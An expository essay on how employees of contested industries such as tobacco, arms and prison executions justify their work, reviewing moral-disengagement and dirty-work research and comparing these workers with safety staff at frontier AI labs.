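# How People in Contested Industries Justify Their Work, and What This Implies for AI Safety Staff

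## What is a contested industry, and why study how its workers see themselves?

A contested industry is a legal industry whose products or methods a substantial part of society considers seriously harmful. Tobacco, arms and oil are familiar examples. These industries employ chemists, accountants, engineers and salespeople whose moral views are mostly similar to their neighbours'. Psychologists and organization scholars have studied for decades how such people think about their work. A similar question has come up more recently about the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some of their own employees believe the technology could do enormous harm.

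Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, hired the chemist William Farone in 1976. He had spent eight years at Lever Brothers, a consumer-goods company, testing the safety of products such as toothpaste and pancake syrup. *Reengineering the Cigarette* (Schwartz, 1999), a magazine profile of Farone, reports that Philip Morris asked him to look for other consumer products it could sell and to make cigarettes safer. Farone later testified that research on reducing the health risks took up about 80 percent of his time, according to *Scientist Claims Cigarette Makers Avoided Safer Smokes* (Convenience Store News). He told Schwartz that in all his years at the company he never heard anyone there deny that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused cancer and emphysema.

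Much of this is Farone's own account, given after Philip Morris dismissed him in 1984, and a company lawyer called him a bitter former employee with a motive to distort. Even so, by his own telling, he spent eight years at a firm whose product killed its customers and thought the work worth doing. In a 1995 statement to the US Food and Drug Administration, he called lowering a cigarette's tar while keeping its nicotine a "valid and useful technical challenge" and said many of his former colleagues had considered it a top priority.

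### Contested industries and dirty work

Business scholars more often speak of "controversial" industries. In *Clearing the Smoke*, Aranda and Simons (2022) use the term for industries whose social approval varies or fluctuates so much that people disagree over their right to exist. They list tobacco, gambling, marijuana and guns, and see similar pressures on soft drinks, energy and genetically modified organisms. The definition of a contested industry is a little narrower because the business must also be legal and its critics must object to serious harm. It includes licensed arms manufacturers but not smugglers.

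Dirty work is work that society regards as physically, socially or morally tainted. The idea goes back to Everett Hughes, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, who wrote in 1951 that work may be dirty because it is physically disgusting, because it wounds the worker's dignity, or because it offends against our more heroic moral ideas. He wanted concepts that would let a researcher compare a junk dealer with a professor without setting out to debunk or patronize either. He also applied the idea to the crimes of the Nazi state. After the Second World War he went to Germany and kept notes of his conversations with ordinary Germans, and in 1962 he published "Good People and Dirty Work", an essay on how respectable people had lived alongside those crimes. Hughes held this respectable majority, who had left the work to others and preferred not to ask about it, partly responsible.

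Two American management scholars, Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner, turned Hughes's remarks into a research programme. Taint, in this literature, is the stigma that attaches to a kind of work and rubs off on the people who do it. Ashforth and Kreiner, in *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, give examples of each kind:

- Physical taint comes from contact with garbage, death or danger.
- Social taint comes from dealing with stigmatized clients, or from serving others in a servile role.
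- Moral taint comes from work that outsiders think wrong, because they see it as sinful, deceptive or confrontational.

Prestigious jobs can still be tainted, as those of defence attorneys and lobbyists are. A "critical mass" of observers is enough to sustain the stereotype that a job is dirty, even if others disagree. The taint also depends largely on what people associate with the work. In one hospital, a morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on. Ashforth and Kreiner suggest that blood on the attendant made people think of death, while blood on the surgeons made them think of lives saved.

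Moral taint matters most in contested industries, and it is probably the hardest kind to live with. Ashforth and Kreiner argued in *Dirty work and dirtier work* that people tend to see physically and socially dirty jobs as more necessary than evil, and morally dirty jobs as "more evil than necessary". Nearly everyone will agree with a sewer worker who says that somebody has to do the job, but a cigarette marketer who says the same cannot count on agreement.

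Dirty work and contested industries overlap only in part. A refuse collector does dirty work in an industry that nobody wants to abolish, while a bookkeeper at an arms company has an ordinary job in a contested one. What falls into each category also changes over time. Ashforth and Kreiner point out that actors, shopkeepers and moneylenders were once morally suspect, and the recession of 2007 to 2009 brought new stigma to investment bankers. *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions*, an analysis of media coverage between 1980 and 2016, divides the American tobacco industry's loss of standing into three phases. The first was a dispute over whether the industry did harm (1980 to 1992), and the second was over who was responsible for it (1993 to 2010). Calling an industry contested therefore describes people's opinions of it. The critics may be right or wrong about the harm, and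 some harmful industries have few critics.

### Why self-regard is a puzzle

Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist, developed a theory of how moral standards govern behaviour, which seems to imply that people in such work should feel bad about themselves. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes how people watch their own conduct, compare it with their standards, and approve or condemn themselves accordingly. A self-sanction is the guilt or self-contempt that people expect to feel if they break their own moral standards, and this expectation restrains them. (Bandura also counts the satisfaction of living up to those standards as a positive self-sanction.) On this theory, someone who sells cigarettes but thinks it wrong to shorten other people's lives should either suffer or leave.

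Yet many people do neither. *How Teachers Can Encourage Moral Behavior* (Bandura, 2020) called this a "pervasive moral paradox", in which people in all walks of life violate their own standards and still think well of themselves. Ashforth and Kreiner described a similar puzzle about social standing. People base part of their identity on their occupation, so a job that others look down on should make them think less of themselves. But *How can you do it?* (Ashforth and Kreiner, 1999) reported that the research indicated "much the opposite".

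*Employers Can Help Workers Ditch "Dirty Work" Label*, a University of Arkansas press release, describes a survey of more than 700 "dirty workers" by researchers who had spent five years studying long-distance truck drivers. Most of the workers took considerable pride in identifying with their job. The researchers' explanation was that workers can know a stigma exists without believing it. But hardly anyone thinks that driving a truck is wrong, so the finding transfers poorly to jobs that people consider immoral. Constant negative opinion also drives people out of these jobs, according to the release, so the workers it hurt most may have left before the survey.

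*Dirty work as seriality* (Jensen and Sandström, 2016) is a small study of contested industries proper, based on two interviews with each of ten employees at a Swedish arms company and two Swedish pornography companies. Most had jobs that carry no stigma elsewhere, such as bookkeeping, sales support or IT administration. These employees had to be constantly ready to deal with their employer's taint, and they had neither a supportive group nor a shared language to help. A sample of ten is too small to show how common this is, and people who have to fend off a stigma don't necessarily believe it. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that everyone in a tainted industry finds a comfortable way to live with the stigma.

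Bandura's evidence on companies has a different weakness, which is that it consists largely of press reports and public statements. These are better evidence of how people defend themselves than of how they feel. He acknowledged that much work remained at the level of whole industries. So a modest statement of the puzzle is that many people in tainted work think better of themselves than the stigma would lead one to expect. The evidence for this is stronger for physical taint than for moral taint.

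Researchers in the two traditions ask different questions. Bandura and his followers study moral disengagement, the reasoning by which people keep a moral standard but avoid self-censure by not applying it to something they do. Bandura described eight mechanisms for it. In his book on the theory, Bandura (2016) asked how otherwise considerate people do cruel things and still live in peace with themselves. Scholars of dirty work study positive identity construction, which is how people build self-respect by forming a favourable view of themselves in their working role. They look for it mainly in the culture of the occupation or work group.

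A psychologist in Bandura's tradition would ask whether the goal of a safer cigarette kept Farone from feeling guilty about the ones already on sale. An organization scholar would be more interested in the colleagues who shared his priorities, and in how a laboratory inside a cigarette company came to see its work as a service to smokers.

The subject matters outside psychology because harmful industries also need ordinary people to do their work. Bandura cites an estimate that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and lists chemists, genetic engineers, advertisers, film actors, legislators and trade officials among the people whose skills the trade relied on. Each did a small part. If many of them had found the work unbearable, the companies would have had to pay more to get it done or go without it.

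### Frontier labs and "better us than them"

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. These models are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data, and can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known.

Safety staff are the employees of these companies who work to reduce the risks of the models. Some test whether a model would help a criminal build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others work on training models to behave as intended, or on detecting when they don't. They worry about dangers ranging from such misuse to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. The heads of all three labs have voiced the same fear, signing a public statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from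 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics conclude that the companies should stop, and this dispute makes frontier AI a contested industry.

An AI company employee who shares the fear that AI could be dangerous needs some explanation for working there. A common one is the "better us than them" argument that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among those who build it. The argument depends on what competitors would do and on how much careful people can change from within.

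AI safety staff resemble Farone, whom Philip Morris paid to make its product less deadly while it went on selling the existing one. Like him, they see themselves as inside harm reducers, meaning people who join or stay in a harmful industry to make it less harmful. But cigarettes were already killing large numbers of people when Farone arrived, whereas the worst harms that safety staff fear from AI are predictions. AI also has uses in medicine and science that cigarettes never had.

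### Explaining a belief and assessing it

A rationalization is a reason someone gives for a choice that something else caused. If a chemist took a job at a cigarette company for the salary and the large laboratory, and only later began to speak of saving smokers' lives, the talk of saving lives would be a rationalization. *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, uses the word more harshly, for the excuses people make to themselves when they fall short of their own ethical standards. That usage assumes the person has done wrong. The first definition does not, so a rationalization can be a good reason for the choice even though it wasn't the person's own reason.

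Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show whether it is true. Schwartz reports that by the late 1990s low-tar cigarettes made up nearly two-thirds of American cigarette sales, mainly because smokers assumed they were safer. The companies profited from this assumption, and it gave smokers a reason not to quit, but neither fact shows that it was false. The evidence against it was that people inhaled low-tar smoke more deeply, puffed more often and sometimes covered the tiny holes near the filter that were meant to dilute the smoke. Farone drew on the same evidence when he argued for cigarettes with less tar but just as much nicotine. His proposal also has to be judged on toxicology and on how people would smoke such cigarettes, whatever he stood to gain from it.

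A sound idea can also come from a self-serving motive. In the mid-1950s, the research director of a tobacco company said it would be wonderful to produce the first cancer-free cigarette, and remarked on what the company could then do to its competitors. The director was thinking of market share, but such a cigarette would still have saved lives.

The vocabulary of moral disengagement makes it easy to confuse how a justification works with whether it is right. Saying that someone has disengaged implies that their conduct is harmful and their justification inadequate. Yet a soldier in a just war and a soldier in an unjust one may both sincerely say that they are defending their country. A psychologist can describe what the two statements have in common and how believing them affects the soldiers' peace of mind, but deciding which soldier is right takes moral argument and facts about the war.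 This is less of a problem in dirty-work research, because Ashforth and Kreiner treat taint as a social perception and can study it without deciding whether the public is right.

Why safety staff believe a justification is also a separate question from whether it is true. Pay, friendships and company culture may explain why a researcher finds "better us than them" convincing, and they may even be mistaken about why they took the job. Whether a rival would build the same systems without them and whether their presence makes those systems safer depend on the rivals, how the company makes decisions and the technology.

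## How do people set aside their own moral standards at work?

An early account of how people excuse their own conduct came from research on teenage delinquents. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, the sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that these boys still accepted at least some of conventional morality. They were responding to an influential school of American criminologists in the 1950s, who held that delinquents followed a code opposed to it. Sykes and Matza pointed out that many delinquents felt guilt or shame after an arrest, admired really honest people, and had rules about whom to leave alone, such as not stealing from friends. Boys who thought theft was right would have had little reason for any of this. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence for the guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders.

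Their own explanation was that moral rules come with exceptions. People who think killing is wrong usually make an exception for enemy soldiers in battle, and the criminal law accepts defences such as necessity, insanity and self-defence. Delinquents, on this account, believe in the rules but stretch the exceptions further than the law or other people would. Sykes and Matza described five ways of doing so, which they called techniques of neutralization:

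- Denial of responsibility: bad company or unloving parents made me do it.
- Denial of injury: I only borrowed the car, and the owner can afford it.
- Denial of the victim: he had it coming.
- Condemnation of the condemners: the police are corrupt, and teachers have favourites.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: I couldn't let my friends down.

Criminologists usually assumed that offenders made up such excuses afterwards. Sykes and Matza thought the excuses could also come first, so that a boy who had already told himself that a shopkeeper was a crook would feel free to steal from the shop. They noted that a boy who blames the slum he grew up in explains himself much as a sociologist might, but they were interested in how the excuse deflects blame, not whether it was true. They also doubted that the excuses worked completely, since many delinquents still felt guilty.

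Bandura built on this work. In a 1973 book on aggression he listed eight "self-absolving practices" that let people hurt others without condemning themselves, and from 1990 he called the process moral disengagement. Most of the eight have a counterpart among the techniques of neutralization, though his list has no equivalent of condemning the condemners. He later replaced one item, gradual desensitization, in which people get used to harming others by small steps, with euphemistic language. His main addition was the idea that the excuses act on self-sanctions, such as expected guilt, whereas Sykes and Matza had written of social controls in general. Self-sanctions restrain people only when something activates them, and each mechanism is a way to prevent that.

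### Eight mechanisms and one engineer

Imagine an engineer, Marta, who designs missile guidance systems. She thinks it is wrong to help kill civilians, but she knows that missiles like hers sometimes kill them. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes eight mechanisms that could let her do this work without being troubled by that belief. Each affects how she views the conduct itself, her responsibility for it, its consequences or its victims.

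Marta can first change how she sees her conduct. Moral justification means presenting a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, as when she tells herself that her missiles protect her country. Bandura thought that armies depend on this mechanism to turn ordinary people into soldiers, redefining the morality of killing largely without changing their personalities. Euphemistic labelling replaces a plain word with a harmless one, so Marta's reports mention "collateral damage" and never dead people. In a 1975 experiment that Bandura cites, people behaved much more cruelly when an assault had a sanitized name than when it was called aggression. Advantageous comparison makes an act look acceptable by comparing it with something worse, as when Marta compares her missile with the unguided bombs that flattened whole cities in the Second World War.

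Bandura considered these three the most effective mechanisms because they can create pride as well as silence guilt. An engineer who believes that her work saves lives can take pride in it. But he distrusted the calculations used to justify violence by comparison. People have to judge that peaceful alternatives would fail and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. Both judgments involve guesses about the future, which bias can easily distort.

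Marta might instead accept that the missiles do harm but play down her own part in it. Displacement of responsibility means attributing one's act to an authority or to circumstances that left no choice. She might say that the defence ministry ordered the system and that officers choose the targets. But Bandura observed that people who disowned all responsibility would be useless to an organization, because they would work only under orders. He therefore distinguished feeling a duty to one's superiors from feeling accountable for the effects of one's work. Marta may test every line of her code and still feel that where the missiles land is not her concern. Diffusion of responsibility means dividing an act among so many people that no one feels responsible for it. Marta writes the software that corrects the missile's course, other teams build the motor and the warhead, and a committee approves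 the design, so each task seems harmless on its own.

Marta can also ignore, play down or dispute the consequences of her work, which Bandura counted as a single mechanism. She measures success as the distance in metres between the aiming point and the point of impact, and she does not watch the footage. When a newspaper reports that a missile has hit a block of flats, she doubts the report. Physical distance makes it easier to disregard the consequences. Bandura cited Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people ordered to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks obeyed less as the stranger's pain became more evident. He also wrote that computer- and laser-guided weapons kill people whom those responsible never see.

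The last two mechanisms concern the victims. Dehumanization means denying people their human qualities, as when Marta thinks of the enemy as savages or simply as coordinates. Attribution of blame means holding the victims responsible for what happens to them. She tells herself that their side started the war and that they chose to live next to a barracks.

People usually combine several of these. Bandura's fullest example is Frank Terpil, a former CIA man who sold weapons and torture equipment to dictators, including Idi Amin of Uganda. Terpil named his business Intercontinental Technology and spoke of "consumer needs". He said he never wanted to know what his customers did with the goods, and he compared himself with the employees of Dow Chemical, which had sold napalm. Terpil was a criminal who fled the country after selling assassination equipment to an undercover FBI agent, but Bandura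 found the case informative mainly because the trade relied on so many people in respectable jobs. Manufacturers, export agents, shippers and bankers each did a small part and could see themselves as doing honest work.

The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is not on the list. It could count as displacement of responsibility if Marta means that competition leaves her no choice, or as a claim about consequences if she means that the missile would work just as well without her.

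### Evidence from schools and prisons

Laboratory experiments had shown that people punish others more harshly when they share the responsibility or see the victim as less than human. But nobody had measured the reasoning that, in theory, links these conditions to harsher punishment. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, developed a questionnaire to measure it and gave it to 799 children aged 10 to 15 near Rome. The children rated their agreement with 32 statements excusing behaviour such as fighting, insults, lying and theft, with four statements for each mechanism. Mothers, teachers and classmates also rated the children's behaviour, so the results do not rely only on the children's own reports.

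Children who accepted more of the excuses tended to behave worse. Correlations express the strength of such a link, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. Among the elementary pupils, the correlation between disengagement and aggression ranged from .22 when teachers rated the aggression to .52 when the children rated their own. The researchers also grouped the mechanisms by the point at which they act:

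| Point of disengagement | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | .42 | .34 |
| Responsibility | .19 | .16 |
| Consequences | .21 | .15 |
| Victims | .39 | .33 |

Among children, excuses about the conduct and the victims correlated with bad behaviour about twice as strongly as the other excuses did. This may not hold in companies, because children who fight or steal seldom have superiors to blame or a division of labour that obscures their own part.

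The result for guilt is weaker. According to the theory, disengagement works by reducing the guilt people expect to feel, yet among the older pupils the correlation between the two was only −.18. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the researchers collected all their data at about the same time. Children who misbehave for other reasons may learn to make excuses. Bandura and colleagues acknowledged the problem but pointed to the laboratory experiments, in which changing the conditions changed how people behaved. They also tested two statistical models in which an aggressive temperament came first, and both fitted the data poorly. Luo and Bussey, in *Moral disengagement in youth*, have since pooled research on young people to look for circumstances that strengthen or weaken the link.

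Unlike schoolyard fights, most work in contested industries doesn't break the rules. Executions are a closer parallel, since the state orders them and pays people to carry them out. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of prison staff in three Southern US states. Execution teams put the prisoners to death, support teams comforted the families of the murder victims and of the condemned prisoners, and other guards had no part in executions. The execution teams justified executions, dehumanized the prisoners and disavowed responsibility more than the other two groups did. Both of those groups tended to reject such reasoning, the support teams more firmly than the guards.

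The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* says that nearly 250 people were interviewed and that staff disengaged more the closer they were to the execution. But the support teams were closer than the guards and disengaged less, so the kind of task seems to matter as well as the distance.

In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes how prisons made it easier for execution team members to feel uninvolved by dividing the work. One member strapped down the left leg, another the right, and others the arms and torso or the head. Team members said that the decision belonged to judges and juries, and that the job was easier if they didn't get to know the inmates. The work also became routine. One man was upset by his first execution but not by the next two or three. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he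 said, so he had evidently kept some of his old standard.

The study compared existing groups, so it is unclear whether taking part in executions changed how people thought or whether people who already thought that way were more willing to join the team. Bandura favoured the first explanation and reported that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. But support staff also spent time with the victims' families and heard in detail how the murders had happened, which can explain the change without any self-deception. Someone who learns more about a crime may come to think that the murderer deserves to die, and people who favour the death penalty would call that a better-informed judgment.

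### Evidence from companies

White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, applied the theory to four industries that had damaged people's health: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make PVC plastic) and silica, whose dust scars the lungs. They read internal documents and public statements about the industries' research and recorded each mode of disengagement they recognized. Each industry used all but one of the modes. The researchers counted disparagement of critics as well as of victims, which brought back Sykes and Matza's "condemnation of the condemners."

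The four industries were very different, yet they used nearly the same justifications. But all four had done serious harm, so the study cannot show whether a harmless company facing a false accusation would use the same phrases in its files. The documents were also not a random sample. Two historians, David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, had collected those on lead, vinyl chloride and silica for their own research. Internal papers are better evidence of what managers believed than press releases are, but they still show what people chose to write down at work, which may be quite different from what they thought.

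Surveys of employees give a closer view of how individuals reason. Many study unethical pro-organizational behaviour, which means breaking ethical norms for the employer's benefit, such as by hiding a product's faults from customers. *Exploring the Antecedents of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) pooled 67 samples with 20,957 people and found moral disengagement among the factors linked to it. A larger 2026 analysis, *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour*, covers 410 studies and 140,808 people.

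The 2026 analysis separates two routes to such behaviour. For employees under stress from the organization, moral disengagement helped explain the link between stress and misconduct. For employees who felt drawn to the organization, the link was identification, meaning that people treat the employer's successes and failures as their own. The two routes probably overlap, since Sykes and Matza counted loyalty to one's own group among the techniques of neutralization.

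These numbers are large, but they concern acts the researchers had already classed as unethical. Hiding a fault from customers is wrong in any industry, whereas Marta's critics object to work she does openly and well. The surveys are therefore good evidence that disengagement is associated with misconduct at work, but much weaker evidence that it explains how people live with ordinary jobs in contested industries.

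### A process or a trait?

Researchers disagree about what moral disengagement scales measure. Bandura described it as a process, something a person does to excuse a particular act, but many later researchers have studied it as a trait, a stable tendency to make excuses of all kinds. Two widely used questionnaires, from 2008 and 2012, measure the trait. People who score high on them agree with excuses in general, but they may never have used one at work.

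Whether disengagement is a process or a trait affects what a study can show. Suppose a company sets impossible sales targets and its staff start to cheat. If disengagement is a process, the pressure may have caused it, and it may in turn have made the cheating possible, which would make it a mediator in statistical terms. If it is a trait, it was there before the targets were set, so the pressure did not produce it, but it can explain why some employees cheat under pressure and others don't, which makes it a moderator. The process view also fits the idea that ordinary people cheat in bad circumstances, while the trait view fits the idea that a few bad employees are to blame.

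Schaefer and Bouwmeester, two business-ethics scholars, checked 56 studies of moral disengagement in organizations and found that 27 consistently treated it as a process, 13 consistently treated it as a trait, and 16 confused the two. The most common fault, in eight of the 16, was to describe a process but measure the trait in a survey that could only show correlations. They noted that the same scales can be adequate in an experiment, because a difference between groups that received different treatment points to a process. An earlier review had listed 23 personal characteristics that lead to moral disengagement, but they found unambiguous evidence about the process for only nine.

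*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) still mixes the two ideas, describing moral disengagement at work as a set of cognitive tactics but also examining its roots in personality. The same researchers have also pointed out a gap in the evidence on guilt. People with a high trait score expect to feel less guilty about doing wrong, and *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked whether they do feel less guilty afterwards. The answer matters a good deal for people who spend decades in a contested industry.

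In 2018 Bandura wrote that moral disengagement is not a character trait and that some studies were using faulty measures of it. But he had helped to create the confusion about whether it is a trait. His own 1996 study combined each child's answers about fights, thefts and lies into one score for "proneness to moral disengagement" and used the term "high moral disengagers". That score seems to measure a general tendency.

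Schaefer and Bouwmeester also objected that Bandura defined moral disengagement only by listing eight mechanisms, which gives no rule for deciding whether a ninth belongs. They defined process moral disengagement as reasoning that shifts a person's judgment from "behaviour B by actor A is morally wrong" towards "behaviour B is not morally wrong" or "actor A is not responsible for behaviour B". This reasoning happens in the person's own mind, reinterprets existing beliefs without replacing them, and applies only to one act or kind of act, leaving the person's other moral judgments unchanged. An engineer who gave up all her moral views, or never had any, would not be disengaging.

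The shift can be partial. Marta may move from "it is wrong to build this" to "it is not as wrong as what the other side builds", or from "I am responsible" to "I am not the only one responsible". She can also make both shifts at once. Moral justification and dehumanization change how she judges the act, while displacement and diffusion of responsibility change how she judges herself. Schaefer and Bouwmeester treated euphemism as a tool that helps with either change, not as a separate mechanism.

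Their definition also covers mechanisms missing from Bandura's list, several of which they took from other scholars. People may say that whatever is legal is acceptable, or that nobody else objected. They may believe that their good deeds elsewhere, such as generosity at home, make up for harm at work. They may also plead self-defence, like an executive who argues that the firm has to pay bribes because its competitors would. This is similar to the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, which experimenters have studied separately.

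### When the act may not be wrong

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement assumes that the act being justified is wrong. His diagram of the process begins with the words "reprehensible conduct", and most of his examples, such as massacres, torture and terrorism, are clearly wrong. Sykes and Matza could make a similar assumption because the boys they wrote about had broken the law. In a contested industry, people disagree about whether the work is wrong, so a researcher who codes an arms engineer's interview for moral disengagement has to settle that question first or assume an answer.

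The execution study shows how easily researchers can make this assumption. *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, a report on the study in the newspaper La Nación, quotes some of the 19 statements that the staff rated. One was that murderers have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes, and another was that prisons now carry out the death penalty in ways that minimize suffering. Agreement counted towards moral disengagement. Yet the first statement is a position in moral philosophy that serious people defend, and the second is a claim about medicine and prison procedure that may be true or false. The questionnaire therefore can't show whether staff who agreed were making excuses, as an opponent of capital punishment would think, or believed in what they do, as a supporter would.

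One of Bandura's own examples shows the difficulty even more clearly. In 1968 a US helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, came upon American soldiers massacring civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. He put his helicopter in the line of fire and ordered his gunner to shoot the approaching soldiers if they tried to harm a woman and her children. Thompson was ready to have his own countrymen killed, and the reason he gave was a worthy one, that the villagers were looking to him for help. Anyone who coded that explanation by its form alone would have to record a moral justification. Bandura presented the rescue as an example of moral courage, surely rightly, but he could do so only because he had judged that the rescue was right and the massacre wrong.

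Schaefer and Bouwmeester's definition avoids part of this problem because they deliberately left unethical behaviour out of it. It requires only that a person first judged an act to be wrong and then reasoned their way towards another view. But the first judgment may have been the mistaken one. A doctor who was brought up to think blood transfusion sinful makes the same kind of shift when she persuades herself in medical school that saving a life justifies it. And a coder who has only an interview or a memo will often see just the final view. If Marta never thought that designing missiles was wrong, she made no shift, though she might use exactly the same words as someone who did.

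Finding one of Bandura's mechanisms in a justification also does not show that the justification is false. Marta's belief that accurate missiles kill fewer civilians than the weapons they replace fits two of the mechanisms, moral justification and advantageous comparison. To test her belief, researchers would have to count civilian deaths and check whether armies with accurate missiles fire more of them.

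## How do workers in stigmatized jobs come to think well of themselves?

Bandura's theory is mostly about individuals and their consciences, whereas Ashforth and Kreiner's 1999 model is about work groups. In their model, the public's low opinion of a job brings its workers together, and they form a strong occupational or work-group culture that gives each of them ways to think well of the job.

Embalmers, for instance, may find that strangers go quiet on learning what they do for a living, so they talk about their work with other embalmers, who don't react that way. Over the years they build up stories, jokes and beliefs about what embalming is for, and newcomers pick these up along with the technical skills.

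### How a group changes what its job means

The culture offers three ways to change the meaning of the work. Tracy and Scott (2006), in *Sexuality, Masculinity, and Taint Management Among Firefighters and Correctional Officers*, summarize them:

- Reframing gives the work a worthy meaning or explains away the bad one. Pawnbrokers do the first when they say that they provide an invaluable service. A debt collector might do the second by saying that she only holds people to what they signed.
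- Recalibrating changes the standard by which people judge the work. A prison officer who spends most of a shift handing out meals might judge the job by the one fight he broke up.
- Refocusing turns attention to the untainted parts of the job. Crime scene investigators may boast about their pay and unusual hours, and say little about the corpses.

The model also includes two ways of dealing with other people's opinions. One is selective comparison, which means comparing oneself with people who look worse. *Stigma Hierarchies*, a six-year study of sex work in Canada, describes how sex workers rank one another by the kind of work they do. This is a good example of selective comparison, but it fits poorly with the first step of the model, because passing the stigma on to each other made it harder for these workers to find support within the occupation.

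The other way is to discount critics and give more weight to supporters. A defence lawyer might tell herself that the people who despise her for representing burglars would call her if the police arrested their son. Safety+Health's *Shaking off perceptions of ‘dirty work’ can aid employee well-being* describes a University of Cincinnati survey of 250 American and British workers who considered their work dirty. Those who cared less about society's view of their occupation were less emotionally exhausted. That fits the model, though exhaustion may also make people take criticism harder.

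### Tests and extensions of the model

Tracy and Scott compared two occupations that deal with similar kinds of dirt. Tracy spent 171 hours on research in a women's prison and a county jail, Scott spent 99 hours observing firefighters in two American cities, and together they recorded 42 formal interviews. Officers and firefighters both work with people whom others avoid. Many of the firefighters' emergency calls, for example, come from the homeless, the poor and the elderly. The two groups often used similar techniques to manage the taint, but with very different results. One firefighter said the job was almost like being worshipped, while a prison officer called her own occupation "the scum of law enforcement".

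Tracy and Scott explained the difference by what the public already believed. Firefighters could draw on a popular image of masculine heroism, while prison officers had to contend with being seen as babysitters or brutes. A work group therefore can't give its job any meaning it likes, and it helps a great deal if outsiders already half believe the flattering version. Tracy and Scott also pointed out that much of the evidence for pride in dirty work comes from men in "manly" jobs. Studies of strippers and campus security officers found that these workers had more trouble building self-esteem.

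Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss (2006), in *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work*, extended the theory without reporting a new sample. They argued that nearly all work carries some stigma and that it matters how much of the job the stigma covers. Handling bodily fluids is only part of a doctor's job, whereas the stigma of being an embalmer or a prison guard covers the whole occupation. They expected workers with a partial stigma to distance themselves from the occupation, and workers with a pervasive one to be ambivalent. Ambivalent workers want to defend their occupation but have partly absorbed society's view of it. For this they drew on system justification theory, which holds that people tend to accept the existing social order as fair even when it ranks them low.

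Some workers think well of themselves without an occupational culture. *Social Identity and Extreme Work* (2013) draws on interviews with 18 Haitian nursing assistants near Boston and 37 office cleaners, most of them from Mexico and Central America, in four American cities. They mainly saw their jobs as a temporary step towards a better life, and they drew self-respect from their churches, families and communities. This counts against the claim that the work group is the main source of esteem, at least among immigrants who took the job because they had few other options.

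Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues (2007), in *Normalizing dirty work*, turned to the managers of tainted work, interviewing 54 of them in 18 occupations. The managers were well aware of the stigma and described four kinds of practice for countering it:

- They taught occupational ideologies, meaning shared beliefs about why the work matters.
- They relied on social buffers, groups in which the job counts as normal. Management Resources, in a digest of the study for business readers, gives the example of embalmers at meetings of their trade association.
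- They confronted clients and the public about their attitudes.
- They used defensive tactics to protect themselves and their staff from the stigma.

The managers had good reason to keep their staff content, so these beliefs can come from an employer as well as from colleagues after work. But the study was exploratory, and interviews with managers cannot show whether the practices worked on their staff.

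### Why moral taint is harder to counter

People who object to a job on moral grounds often want nobody to do it, so its workers can't defend it simply by saying it is necessary. In *Dirty work and dirtier work* (2014), Ashforth and Kreiner therefore treat moral taint as the most serious threat to a worker's identity. They predicted that morally tainted workers would feel more like a distinct group, rely more on one another for support, and attack their critics more. They also expected the organization to do more of the defending.

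Being able to choose a job probably makes its stigma worse. In *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, Ashforth and Kreiner noted that as people gained more freedom to choose their occupations, outsiders began to blame those in low-prestige dirty work for choosing badly. They were writing about jobs such as housecleaning, but an engineer or chemist with several job offers is easier to blame than a cleaner with only one.

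The predictions about moral taint are theoretical propositions, and the evidence on solidarity is mixed. The Canadian sex workers had trouble finding support within their occupation, and Jensen and Sandström's Swedish interviewees had no supportive group. A bookkeeper at an arms company may have more in common with other bookkeepers than with the people who design the weapons.

Workers who think well of themselves may still fail to convince anyone else. In *The catch-22 of countering a moral occupational stigma in employee-customer interactions*, Mikolon, Alavi and Reynders (2020) ran two field studies and an experiment, with one dataset covering 128,549 transactions between employees and customers. They found that employees who tried to counter the stigma could reinforce it, because, they argued, customers interpret a worker's behavior according to what they already expect. Imperial Business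 School, where Mikolon works, reports that it backfires when workers claim to be less immoral than their competitors. A salesman who says he is one of the honest ones, for example, reminds the customer that many are not. The school also reports that past successes and testimonials from earlier clients may help.

### Four routes to a positive identity

Not all self-respect at work is a defence against stigma. Dutton, Roberts and Bednar (2010), in *Pathways for positive identity construction at work*, sorted research on work identities by what makes an identity positive, and found four answers. Marta, the imaginary missile engineer, could use any of them:

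- Virtue: she sees herself as having good qualities, such as courage or integrity.
- Evaluation: she values being a missile engineer, or people whose opinion matters to her do.
- Development: she is becoming a better engineer, or growing into a new role.
- Structure: the parts of her life fit together, so that she is much the same person at work as at home.

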